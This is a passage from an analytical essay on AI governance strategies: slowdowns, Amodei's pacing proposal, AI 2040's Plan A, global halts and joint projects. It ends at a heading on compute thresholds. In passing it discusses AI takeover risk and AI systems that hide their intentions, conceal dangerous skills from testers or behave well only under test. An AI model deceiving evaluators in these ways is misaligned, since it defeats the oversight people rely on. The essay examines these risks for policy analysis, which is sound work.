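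## Coordinated slowdowns to buy time for alignment research

A slowdown asks for less than a halt, and it is much easier to justify on the moderate view. Someone who thinks alignment needs a few extra years of work on advanced models wants those years, and also wants the models to keep coming. The case for an agreement that would supply both has four premises:

1. On the present course, developers will build dangerously capable AI before they know how to align it.
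2. If development slowed, people would use the extra time for alignment research.
3. The research would succeed within that time.
4. Rivals would slow down too, or would be too far behind to catch up.

Even someone who accepts the first premise may doubt the rest. If each of the other three has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. A slowdown that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% if all the premises held would then cut it by about five percentage points on average. That reduction may still be well worth having, but the estimate assumes that a failed slowdown does no harm. If the fourth premise is false, a careful developer could lose its lead to a careless one.

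### Why a slowdown fits the moderate view

Suppose dangerous systems are two years away if the race continues and five years away under an agreement. Researchers will finish in time either way if alignment takes one year, and too late either way if it takes thirty. The agreement changes the outcome only if alignment takes between two and five years.

Few people are sure how long alignment will take, but they can still estimate how likely an agreement is to make the difference. If an agreement extends the time available from two years to five, it makes the difference only when alignment takes between two and five years. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment takes less than two years, a 30% chance that it takes two to five and a 30% chance that it takes longer should therefore give the agreement a 30% chance of making the difference. That chance is at most 5% for an optimist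 who is 95% sure that two years is enough, or for a pessimist who is 95% sure that five years is too little.

The moderate view also favours a slowdown over a halt because researchers would keep getting more capable models to study. If the main obstacle is a missing theory, or if no test can confirm success in advance, new models help much less and each one brings the danger nearer. A pessimist might still support a slowdown to gain time to negotiate something stricter.

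### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. The week his essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

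Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks for similar reasons.
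2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects legal obstacles to some of this, since competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and thinks governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could come first.

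The first step is meant to let companies check one another's promises, though it doesn't by itself give researchers more time. Such checks matter because rivals who can't see each other's internal models may race even when both would prefer to hold back. Anthropic adopted the step immediately. Nolan reports that the evaluators have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without Anthropic editing them.

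Amodei wants companies to take long enough over each model to align it, rather than stop training models, and wants outsiders to confirm that they have done so. He rejects the pause proposed in 2023 because, he says, studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

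The progress Leike described gives some support to the idea that a slowdown would help alignment research, since the measured alignment of Anthropic's models improved a lot within 2025. But the improvement was on problems people could see. If the remaining problem is systems that hide their intentions, as Hubinger fears, a year or two of similar progress may leave most of it unsolved.

The heads of rival companies quickly backed Amodei, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the idea of a global slowdown as gaining support. Eleven weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported some progress. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed on their incident channel. Amodei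 now wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic also announced two measures of its own. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

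The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose a company takes three months to build each generation of AI and can't start on the next until the last one is free to help. It builds four generations a year with no wait, about 3.5 with a 14-day wait, 2.4 with a 60-day wait and two with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's own rule is therefore a fairly small constraint, and a six-week delay is only 6–12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Investors did not seem to mind; Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

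In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but objects to Amodei's underlying claim that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that even the best practices at Anthropic are "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, the third premise fails for a slowdown of one or two years, however well companies and governments carry it out.

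The other difficulty is that China may not agree to slow down. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping American controls on chip exports, so his plan relies partly on those controls to hold China back if it refuses. If China is seven months behind, as Finke estimates, a two-year slowdown that it ignored would last more than three times as long as America's lead. The plan would then work only if a shortage of chips slowed Chinese developers by nearly as much as the agreement slowed American ones.

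### AI 2040's Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a much longer slowdown that China would join from the start. Its six authors think companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years. They call their proposal Plan A and tell it as a story, because they think most AI policies look much weaker once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They present it as a recommendation and don't predict that governments will follow it. The story runs roughly as follows:

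1. In 2029, the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. They declare where their AI chips are and stop all new training for a time, while inspectors check that the chips are only running existing models.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes. Companies publish their research and give outsiders access to their models, though not to the weights. If one government dislikes a method that someone else is developing, the two governments discuss it and may ban it.
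3. AI improves mainly because companies use more compute. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and AI reaches the level of top human experts.
4. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them. America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada.
5. Alignment research continues with the help of these systems, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

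Plan A keeps model weights secret because anyone who had them could remove a model's safeguards or use it to start a hidden project. It forecasts that, without a deal, AI could go from matching top experts to superintelligence in about two months. This period would be extremely valuable for alignment if Leike is right that AI systems at roughly human level can do the research, and Plan A is designed to extend it to years.

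The plan relies on compute because software progress is harder to control. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, explains that developers with enough chips can make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in ordinary language that people can read. With fewer chips, they may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal strings of numbers that nobody can read directly. New software is also likely to leak to secret projects.

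Amodei wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, while Plan A lets other countries catch up. China therefore has much more reason to sign Plan A than Amodei's proposal, and the United States has much less.

### How much time each plan buys

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had already ranked possible plans in 2025 by how much political will they need and how much time they buy. The first three columns of the table give that ranking, and the last shows roughly where the newer proposals fit.

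| Plan | Who has to be willing | Time for safety work | Proposals from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | *AI 2040*'s deal |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Amodei's coordination among democracies |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, from its own lead | Anthropic's six-week delay, at most |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited compute | |
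| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Zvi notes in his introduction to Plan A that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants at forecasting AI in 2025. That is a good reason to take his judgement seriously, though predicting a year of AI progress is very different from predicting whether AI will take over.

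The table also shows that people whose beliefs are all "moderate" by the definition used here can disagree about how much coordination is needed. If alignment needs another six months of work, one responsible company with a good lead could do it without a treaty. If it needs two years, the US government might be able to arrange a slowdown of that length while holding China back. If it needs eight, only an international agreement would last long enough, so this is the only one of the three beliefs that clearly requires binding rules between states.

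### Whether alignment research needs frontier models

In 2023, Nora Belrose objected to a pause partly because alignment researchers learn by trying their methods on new models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the reasoning behind this objection. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need strong ones to study. More capable AI can also do some of the research. If alignment progresses only when AI does, a slowdown would delay both equally, and the world would be no better prepared when dangerous systems arrived.

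Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects the 2023 pause because of it. He disagrees with Belrose about how much researchers can still learn from the models they already have.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a slowdown gives researchers longer with each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, companies replace each model twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it as an assistant. Suppose researchers learn half of what there is to learn from a model in the first six months, and half of the rest in the next six. They would miss 50% if companies replaced their models every six months, but only 25% if companies replaced them once a year. But if researchers learned nearly everything useful in the first few weeks, a slowdown would achieve very little.

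They also argue that much safety research is useful only if somebody can act on it. Following Carlsmith, they compare the most capable system a developer has built with the most capable one it could build safely. Many researchers work on tests that show when a developer is about to exceed that safe limit. In a race, a company that gets such a warning may feel unable to stop, and then the test has achieved almost nothing. A slowdown would therefore make existing research more valuable, even without new discoveries.

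### Whether companies would use the time well

A slowdown does not reduce the risk if companies use the extra time for something other than alignment research. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to align superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this promise, and the company disbanded the team in 2024.

The share of its research that a company devotes to alignment can matter as much as the length of the slowdown. A company that devotes 5% does as much alignment research in two years as a company of the same size that devotes 20% does in six months. Raising the share at a company that devotes 5% could therefore be a much easier way to make progress on alignment than negotiating a treaty.

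A slowdown might raise the share of research effort that goes to alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think fierce competition pushes companies to put most of their people and AI systems to work on making AI more capable. If an agreement limited how fast capabilities could grow, companies would have less reason to do this. They might move researchers to alignment, or to new products, which would earn more money.

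Amodei says pacing must not be "an empty exercise". The evaluators he proposes could report whether a company had moved people and compute to safety work, but they couldn't require this unless a law or treaty set a minimum. Companies could then meet the minimum by relabeling ordinary product testing as alignment work. Plan A would make all AI research public, so outsiders could judge it. But rivals could also copy it, which gives companies less reason to fund any research, including safety research.

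### What happens if the slowdown collapses

Davidson raises the most serious objection to Plan A. He compares it to holding back a fire outside a city while building huge structures out of dry tinder to study the fire. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Plan A holds it back by freezing software progress from about 2030. The tinder is compute, which meanwhile grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

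*AI 2040* estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The table shows what this would mean if the deal broke down, assuming the explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 times as much | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
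| 2040 | 10,000 times as much | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Software could make the collapse worse. Companies would publish algorithms that the governments then judged too dangerous to use, so a cheat could start using all of them at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips to cheat, and each might decide to go first for fear that another was about to.

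*AI 2040* acknowledges this problem and proposes threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres. America's and China's chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted messages from the other country. Davidson doubts that this would be fast enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the explosion might already be over, or the cheat might have copied its new AI elsewhere.

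Davidson worries even more that governments would not carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to retaliate, but under Plan A the fear of retaliation protects the country that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and Davidson thinks both countries could lose most of their physical economies.

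Retaliating might even leave China further behind. Under the plan, both countries also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they had before the deal. Davidson calculates that China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to about a tenth as much. It would have good reason to retaliate only if it still believed that an intelligence explosion could end in an AI takeover. The threat of retaliation might therefore stop being credible if a new president thought alignment was easy.

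One fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but like automated nuclear launch, it could be triggered by a false alarm, which could destroy much of the world economy.

Davidson leans towards a slowdown in which governments freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave much less computing power to fuel rapid AI progress if the deal collapsed. But AI might become harder to understand sooner, and more of the new software would leak to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and he would start with software mainly because that is easier to reverse. Governments could always add chips later, while few would agree to destroy thousands of valuable data centres. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that building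 the data centres is a good idea only if growing quickly has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify the deal, and the threat of destruction works.

How much stockpiling chips adds to the risk depends on how hard alignment is. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. If the risk is only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, stockpiling chips could greatly increase it. The table uses invented risks of catastrophe to show how likely a deal must be to hold before it is better than no deal.

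| View of alignment | No deal | Deal holds | Deal collapses | How likely the deal must be to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 10% | 3% | 50% | 85% |
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 70% | 33% |
| Very hard | 99% | 90% | 99.5% | 5% |

A pessimist about alignment can accept a very fragile deal, but it would reduce risk by only nine percentage points even if it held. On the moderate view, a successful deal reduces risk by 40 points, so it is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy should accept only a deal that is very unlikely to collapse or one that doesn't involve stockpiling chips.

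Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and software. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race and a single dictator might rule the world. He still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship, and he is broadly sympathetic to it.

### Preparing for no global deal

In October 2026, Scott Alexander argued in *Against SURA* that people who want a global deal should also prepare for not getting one. SURA is his name for the strategy "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters think a company that takes misalignment seriously should stop building frontier AI even if its rivals continue, that worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others don't.

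Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that if it doesn't, a lot will depend on whether the leading companies care about alignment. If the most careful people have all left by then, less careful ones will build superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Alexander's fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C, in four steps:

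1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before their rivals catch up.

In 2025, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on improving plans C and D, which supports Alexander. Greenblatt and Larsen have also drafted a list, which they call very rough, of what a responsible company should work on in this situation. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their list.

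Buterin objects that the fallback is almost the same as an ordinary race, because every company and country can tell itself that it is the responsible one and must stay ahead of the bad ones. If they all act on this, nobody slows down. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. Alexander accepts that those companies might not agree on a pause.

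Racing for a lead also uses up research time. Suppose it lengthens the careful companies' final pause from three months to six but brings dangerous AI six months closer, so they lose three months overall. The trade is still worthwhile if a month of research on the finished system is worth more than two months of research now, and Alexander's opponents cannot easily disprove that claim.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants that a global deal is unlikely, so the fallback matters, but he thinks people exaggerate the conflict between the two. For example, when a researcher quits and explains why, the public learns about the danger and the companies may become more careful.

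In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company stops trying to make its AI more capable, decides for itself what that means in practice, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training. It would lose some of its lead but keep its staff and still be able to resume. Irving admits that companies may find a conditional pause no easier to accept than a simple one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

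The value of protecting the fallback depends on how likely it is to work. Suppose a global deal has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with a deal and 40% without one. The total risk is then 34%. If many careful researchers quit in protest, the chance of a deal might rise to 25%, but the risk without one might rise to 45%. The total risk would then be about 36%, so in this example the researchers should stay.

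A pessimist might think the risk without a deal is 90% if careful employees stay and 92% if they leave, because even careful people can do little in a race. A mass resignation with the same effect on the chance of a deal would then lower the pessimist's estimate of total risk from 74% to about 72%. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree completely about the politics and still give a worried employee opposite advice.

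## If alignment is very hard: a global halt or a single international project

A few extra years will not be enough if alignment takes thirty, or if nobody can tell whether a method works until the world already depends on it. In either case, states could agree to stop frontier development everywhere until people know how to continue safely, or they could hand all of it to a single project with no rivals. Both options require far more from governments than a slowdown does, and they suit different explanations of why alignment would fail.

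### Why uncertainty favours a long halt

MIRI's draft treaty would keep its bans on large training runs and on research towards superintelligence until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. That could take decades, but Scher and colleagues don't claim to know that it will. They argue that the world should prepare for a long halt in case one is needed, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, and that leaders might later decide a short halt is enough.

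Suppose alignment is equally likely to take 3, 15 or 40 years. A five-year treaty would be long enough only in the first case, while a treaty with no end date could be long enough in all three. If alignment took three years, governments could lift the halt then. The open-ended treaty loses this advantage if governments would never lift the halt, as Barnett fears, or if its harsher terms would deter them from signing any treaty.

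One reader of the draft agreed that the world might need to halt for decades, but not that it definitely does. If five years of good research might be enough, slowing that research during the halt would be a serious mistake, and the draft's research ban could slow it. Besides time, researchers need money, compute and capable models to study. Another reader replied that the body running the treaty could grant exceptions, such as extra compute for a safety team that was stuck without it. That could work for occasional experiments, but an alignment experiment on a large model can look much like an attempt to improve the model, so rivals would have reason to suspect every exception.

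Scher and colleagues also reject the idea of letting AI advance and stopping just before it becomes dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so developers might overshoot. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control who runs it and what they do with it, which is much more intrusive than enforcing a ban on training alone. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. It may already be too late to limit inspection to training. If employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are right that their strongest internal models are too unsafe to release, a halt that began in 2027 would have to cover the use of those models from the start.

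Optimists such as Leike expect AI to do much of the alignment research, which could make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but call it an "irresponsible gamble". The first systems able to do research may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need either systems already aligned or a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and doubt anyone could be confident of having achieved either.

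### What people would do with the time

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that time alone would be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that if today's kind of alignment researchers had a hundred years, they would settle on a plausible method that didn't work, and everyone would die then instead of now.

More time would give such researchers more ideas without necessarily making them better at recognising a bad one. Suppose only 1% of proposed methods would work on superintelligence, and researchers approve 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. A method they approve would then have only about a 15% chance of working. To raise that to 90%, they would have to approve no more than about one in a thousand of the methods that wouldn't work. They can't improve their judgement by learning from failures that kill everyone.

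Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares therefore want to make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of alchemists, who couldn't tell the difference between feeling they had learned to make gold and actually knowing how. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a serious problem in aligning them. They think it's reasonable to worry that a group of geniuses might seize power, and they would raise intelligence slowly, starting with people who were visibly altruistic.

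tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives a short argument that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce existential risk. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making them more intelligent probably would. The first step is doubtful, because a slightly less intelligent species might never have invented AI. Smarter people could also build superintelligence sooner. A halt would make that illegal, but it would also have to catch smarter cheats.

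The bigger problem is timing. Many of the methods, such as selecting embryos or editing their genes, act before birth. A reader of *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for at least 20–25 years. The post itself argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still help if the danger were 40 or 50 years away. With companies trying to build superintelligence now, probably only a halt could provide that much time. If the technique took ten years to develop, the first children took 25 years to grow up, and they then needed ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last 45 years. Enhancing adults could be much quicker, but editing the genes of an adult brain would require major breakthroughs.

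Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement can't win a race against AI companies, and say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They also want people to explore several other approaches. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same website, adds that smarter people could help even if they couldn't solve alignment, by designing better treaties and by speeding up medical progress, which would leave less reason to rush. Carlsmith notes that enhanced researchers might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, in which case governments would face the same decisions about which experiments to permit.

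People who dislike human enhancement can still support a halt, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. But a supporter who thinks alignment will never be solved, whether by ordinary researchers, enhanced researchers or AI, is in effect asking for a permanent ban. That may be the right policy if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, though governments would probably find it harder to accept than a halt that might end.

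### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, but suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of successfully solving problems.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project exists that can continue development with due caution.

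World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment or power concentration first. Scher and colleagues expect this to take years even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

The first condition could be very hard to meet during a strict halt. Researchers build a track record by trying their methods on new systems, and a halt stops people from making more capable ones. Researchers could use existing models and small new ones, but success on these might not carry over to superintelligence. The halt could then continue mainly because nobody could produce the evidence needed to end it.

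Carlsmith would rather set safety standards for each new level of capability and let developers advance once they meet them. Governments could adjust the standards if a project outside the agreement was catching up. Scher and colleagues also recognise this problem, and say leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

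### Starting with a single project

Under MIRI's fourth condition, a halt would end with a joint project, but others would start with one. A project with a monopoly would end the race immediately, because nobody else would be allowed to build frontier AI. Researchers who now keep secrets from one another because they work for rival companies could share what they know about safety, and the project could use half its compute for safety without losing customers to a competitor.

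A "CERN for AI" that only operated alongside the AI companies would not stop them from racing. Brundage warns in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that different designs for such a project could have very different results.

The research organisation Forethought examines the idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship, and neither feature requires alignment to be very hard.

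The preferred model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper treats Intelsat as proof that countries can build a commercial technology together. But Intelsat is a discouraging precedent for a project that needs a lasting monopoly. Domestic satellite systems began competing with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and in 2001 it became a private company. Competition between satellite operators is harmless, but an AI project that lost its monopoly after ten years would be back in a race, which is dangerous if alignment is very hard.

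How much safer the project makes the world depends on why developers would otherwise fail. They might know what to do but skip it because a rival is close behind, or they might not know what to do. The table uses invented figures and assumes that a joint project prevents four-fifths of the failures caused by haste and none of the others.

| | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
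|---|---|---|
| Risk from haste in a race | 40% | 5% |
| Risk because nobody knows how to succeed | 5% | 85% |
| Total risk in a race | 45% | 90% |
| Total risk with a joint project | 13% | 86% |

Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for roughly this reason. They say that nobody, including any international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Bringing the world's best researchers together doesn't help enough if they are decades from an answer.

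Supporters can reply that if a monopoly's scientists don't know how to continue safely, they can stop for twenty years without fear of falling behind. The project would then work like a global halt, except that the laboratory would stay open. This is a good reply if the project's leaders would actually stop. But they would be under pressure to continue, because member states would be paying for results and the staff would have joined to build something. There would also be no independent group doing similar work that might notice a mistake the whole project had made.

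Even apart from the risk that someone captures it while it is running, a joint project is also more dangerous than a halt if the arrangement breaks up. Countries leave a halt with roughly the systems they had when it began. After a joint project, the scientists go home knowing how to build the most advanced AI in the world, and each government may suspect that another has kept a copy of it.

### Halting first or advancing under supervision

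A third possibility is *AI 2040*'s Plan A, which stops new training for only about a year and then lets companies advance under a treaty. The alternative, Plan S, begins with a longer halt, though versions of it vary a lot. Lifland, one of the six authors, is most sympathetic to a version that stops for at least three to five years and then advances more slowly than Plan A would. Some critics want to gain more than 25 years.

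*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a test for choosing between Plan S and Plan A. Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would either do little for safety early on or add more danger than it removed. Plan A is better if the deal is unstable and more capable AI would be both helpful and safe.

How long the deal lasts matters because the plans produce their benefits at different times. If it ends after three years, Plan A's researchers will have had increasingly capable AI to study and work with, while Plan S's will have had only older models. Lifland thinks Plan S's researchers would still be better off than in an ordinary race, but would have made much less progress than Plan A's researchers. If the deal lasts for decades, Plan A's early start matters less, and Plan S will have avoided years of risky decisions about whether to train the next system.

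Lifland puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause fails within five years at roughly 35–40%, though he is very unsure. About half of that is the chance that the deal dissolves, and the other half is the chance that it survives but becomes much less effective. He guesses that Plan S would fail more often, because better AI could help countries develop technology that stabilises the deal. If he thought failure was very unlikely, he would consider the two plans close in value, and Plan S might be better.

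Critics of Plan A reply that a halt is simpler to keep, because its rule is to train no new frontier AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Plan A's regulators have to decide repeatedly whether the next system is safe, for years and across dozens of companies, and nobody has yet worked out how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones. One critic thinks the plan makes sense only if governments turn out to be surprisingly good at this, and would first want to see much less corruption in the American government. Lifland accepts that Plan A is more likely than a halt to cause a catastrophe through a misjudgement about when to advance.

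Another objection is that "stop here" is an obvious line, and once countries cross it they may not agree on another. Some critics also doubt that better AI would help enough, because they think AI is weakest at the original thinking that alignment research most needs. If they are right, Plan A brings the danger of more capable systems but little help with alignment.

The next table shows how the choice depends on difficulty, assuming a 40% chance that Plan A's deal lasts long enough. Its figures are also invented.

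| | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under Plan A if the deal lasts | 25% | 60% |
| Risk under Plan A if it collapses | 60% | 85% |
| Total risk under Plan A | 46% | 75% |
| Risk under Plan S if the deal lasts | 10% | 30% |
| Risk under Plan S if it collapses | 75% | 90% |
| How likely Plan S must be to last to beat Plan A | 45% | 25% |

The harder alignment is, the less a lasting deal under Plan A achieves, so a halt can be worth choosing despite a higher risk of collapse. But a harder problem also takes longer to solve, so the halt has to last longer.

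### Whether a halt can last for decades

If the chance of failure stayed at 35–40% in each five-year period, a deal would have about a 36–42% chance of lasting ten years, 13–18% of lasting twenty and 1–2% of lasting the 45 years in the enhancement example. With the figures in the table, a ten-year halt would then beat Plan A if alignment were very hard, but a twenty-year halt would not. The chance of failure would have to fall to about 14% in each five-year period for a 45-year halt to have a 25% chance of lasting.

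This calculation is probably too pessimistic about long periods, because a treaty that survives its early years may become harder to abandon. Even a damaged treaty could slow AI down. *AI 2040* points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after joining and leaving. Although the world has survived these four extra nuclear powers, Scher and colleagues think it could not risk even one country building superintelligence.

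Carlsmith doubts that a halt could hold for several decades because many groups might become able to build dangerous AI, a new leader might withdraw from the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size could make a treaty's limits on computation much too loose before anyone noticed.

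Governments would also find a halt expensive. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, *AI 2040* forecasts that American output would grow by more than 80% a year from 2033, even with the plan's restrictions. The reviewer expects 30–60%. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years. A government that expected even 30% growth would see each year of a halt as an enormous sacrifice, and each new leader would have to decide whether to continue the halt.

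Supporters of a halt answer that societies have held back from human cloning and, to a lesser extent, nuclear power, but neither was expected to give one country dominance over the others. Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The comparison shows that governments can make immense efforts when they are frightened enough. But that effort lasted six years, and a halt might have to continue long after the fear had faded.

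Countries could make a halt harder to break by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, leaving others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft keeps the chips so people can keep using existing AI. Destroying them would also make a secret stockpile more dangerous. A country that had secretly kept 100,000 chips would have only a small share of the world's computing power under Plan A, but might have most of it if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

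### The beliefs behind each option

For someone who thinks alignment is very hard, the choice of policy therefore also depends on their beliefs about politics and about how people would use the time.

| Option | Beliefs that support it |
|---|---|
| Halt for decades | Research on ever stronger AI won't solve alignment in time. Something else might, such as a new theory or smarter researchers. States can keep a ban for that long. |
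| Plan S with a halt of a few years | The deal will probably last. For now, more capable AI would add more danger than it removed. |
| Plan A | The deal may fail early. More capable AI would help safety research more than it endangered people, and governments can judge when to advance. |
| Single project | Developers would fail mainly because of haste. The members can protect the monopoly, and would stop if their scientists were unsure. |

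Someone who is pessimistic about both alignment and treaties would see a high risk of catastrophe under both Plan A and a halt. With the invented figures for very hard alignment, the risk is 75% under Plan A and 81% under a halt with a 15% chance of lasting. Raising that chance to 50% would lower the risk under the halt to 60%. For this person, working out how to make an agreement last may therefore be more valuable than arguing about which one to sign.

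## Limiting capabilities or certifying alignment

MIRI's halt mainly requires inspectors to check how much computation developers use, while *AI 2040*'s Plan A also requires somebody to decide whether the next system is safe enough to build. An agreement could therefore limit capabilities or certify alignment. A capability limit forbids systems above some level of training compute or tested ability, whether or not they are aligned. An alignment certificate permits a system of any ability once its developer has shown that it is safe. Either approach can allow an unsafe system or block a safe one.

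| | What inspectors measure | What they must see | How it blocks safe systems | How it passes dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Operations used in training | The chips, and roughly what they are doing | A large model is harmless | A better algorithm makes a small model dangerous |
| Ability limit | Scores on tests of dangerous skills | The finished model | A skilled model is well behaved and well guarded | Testers miss a skill, or the model hides it |
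| Alignment certificate | How well the evidence supports the developer's argument | The model, its safeguards and often its training | The developer can't prove something true | The model behaves well only under test |

### Compute thresholds

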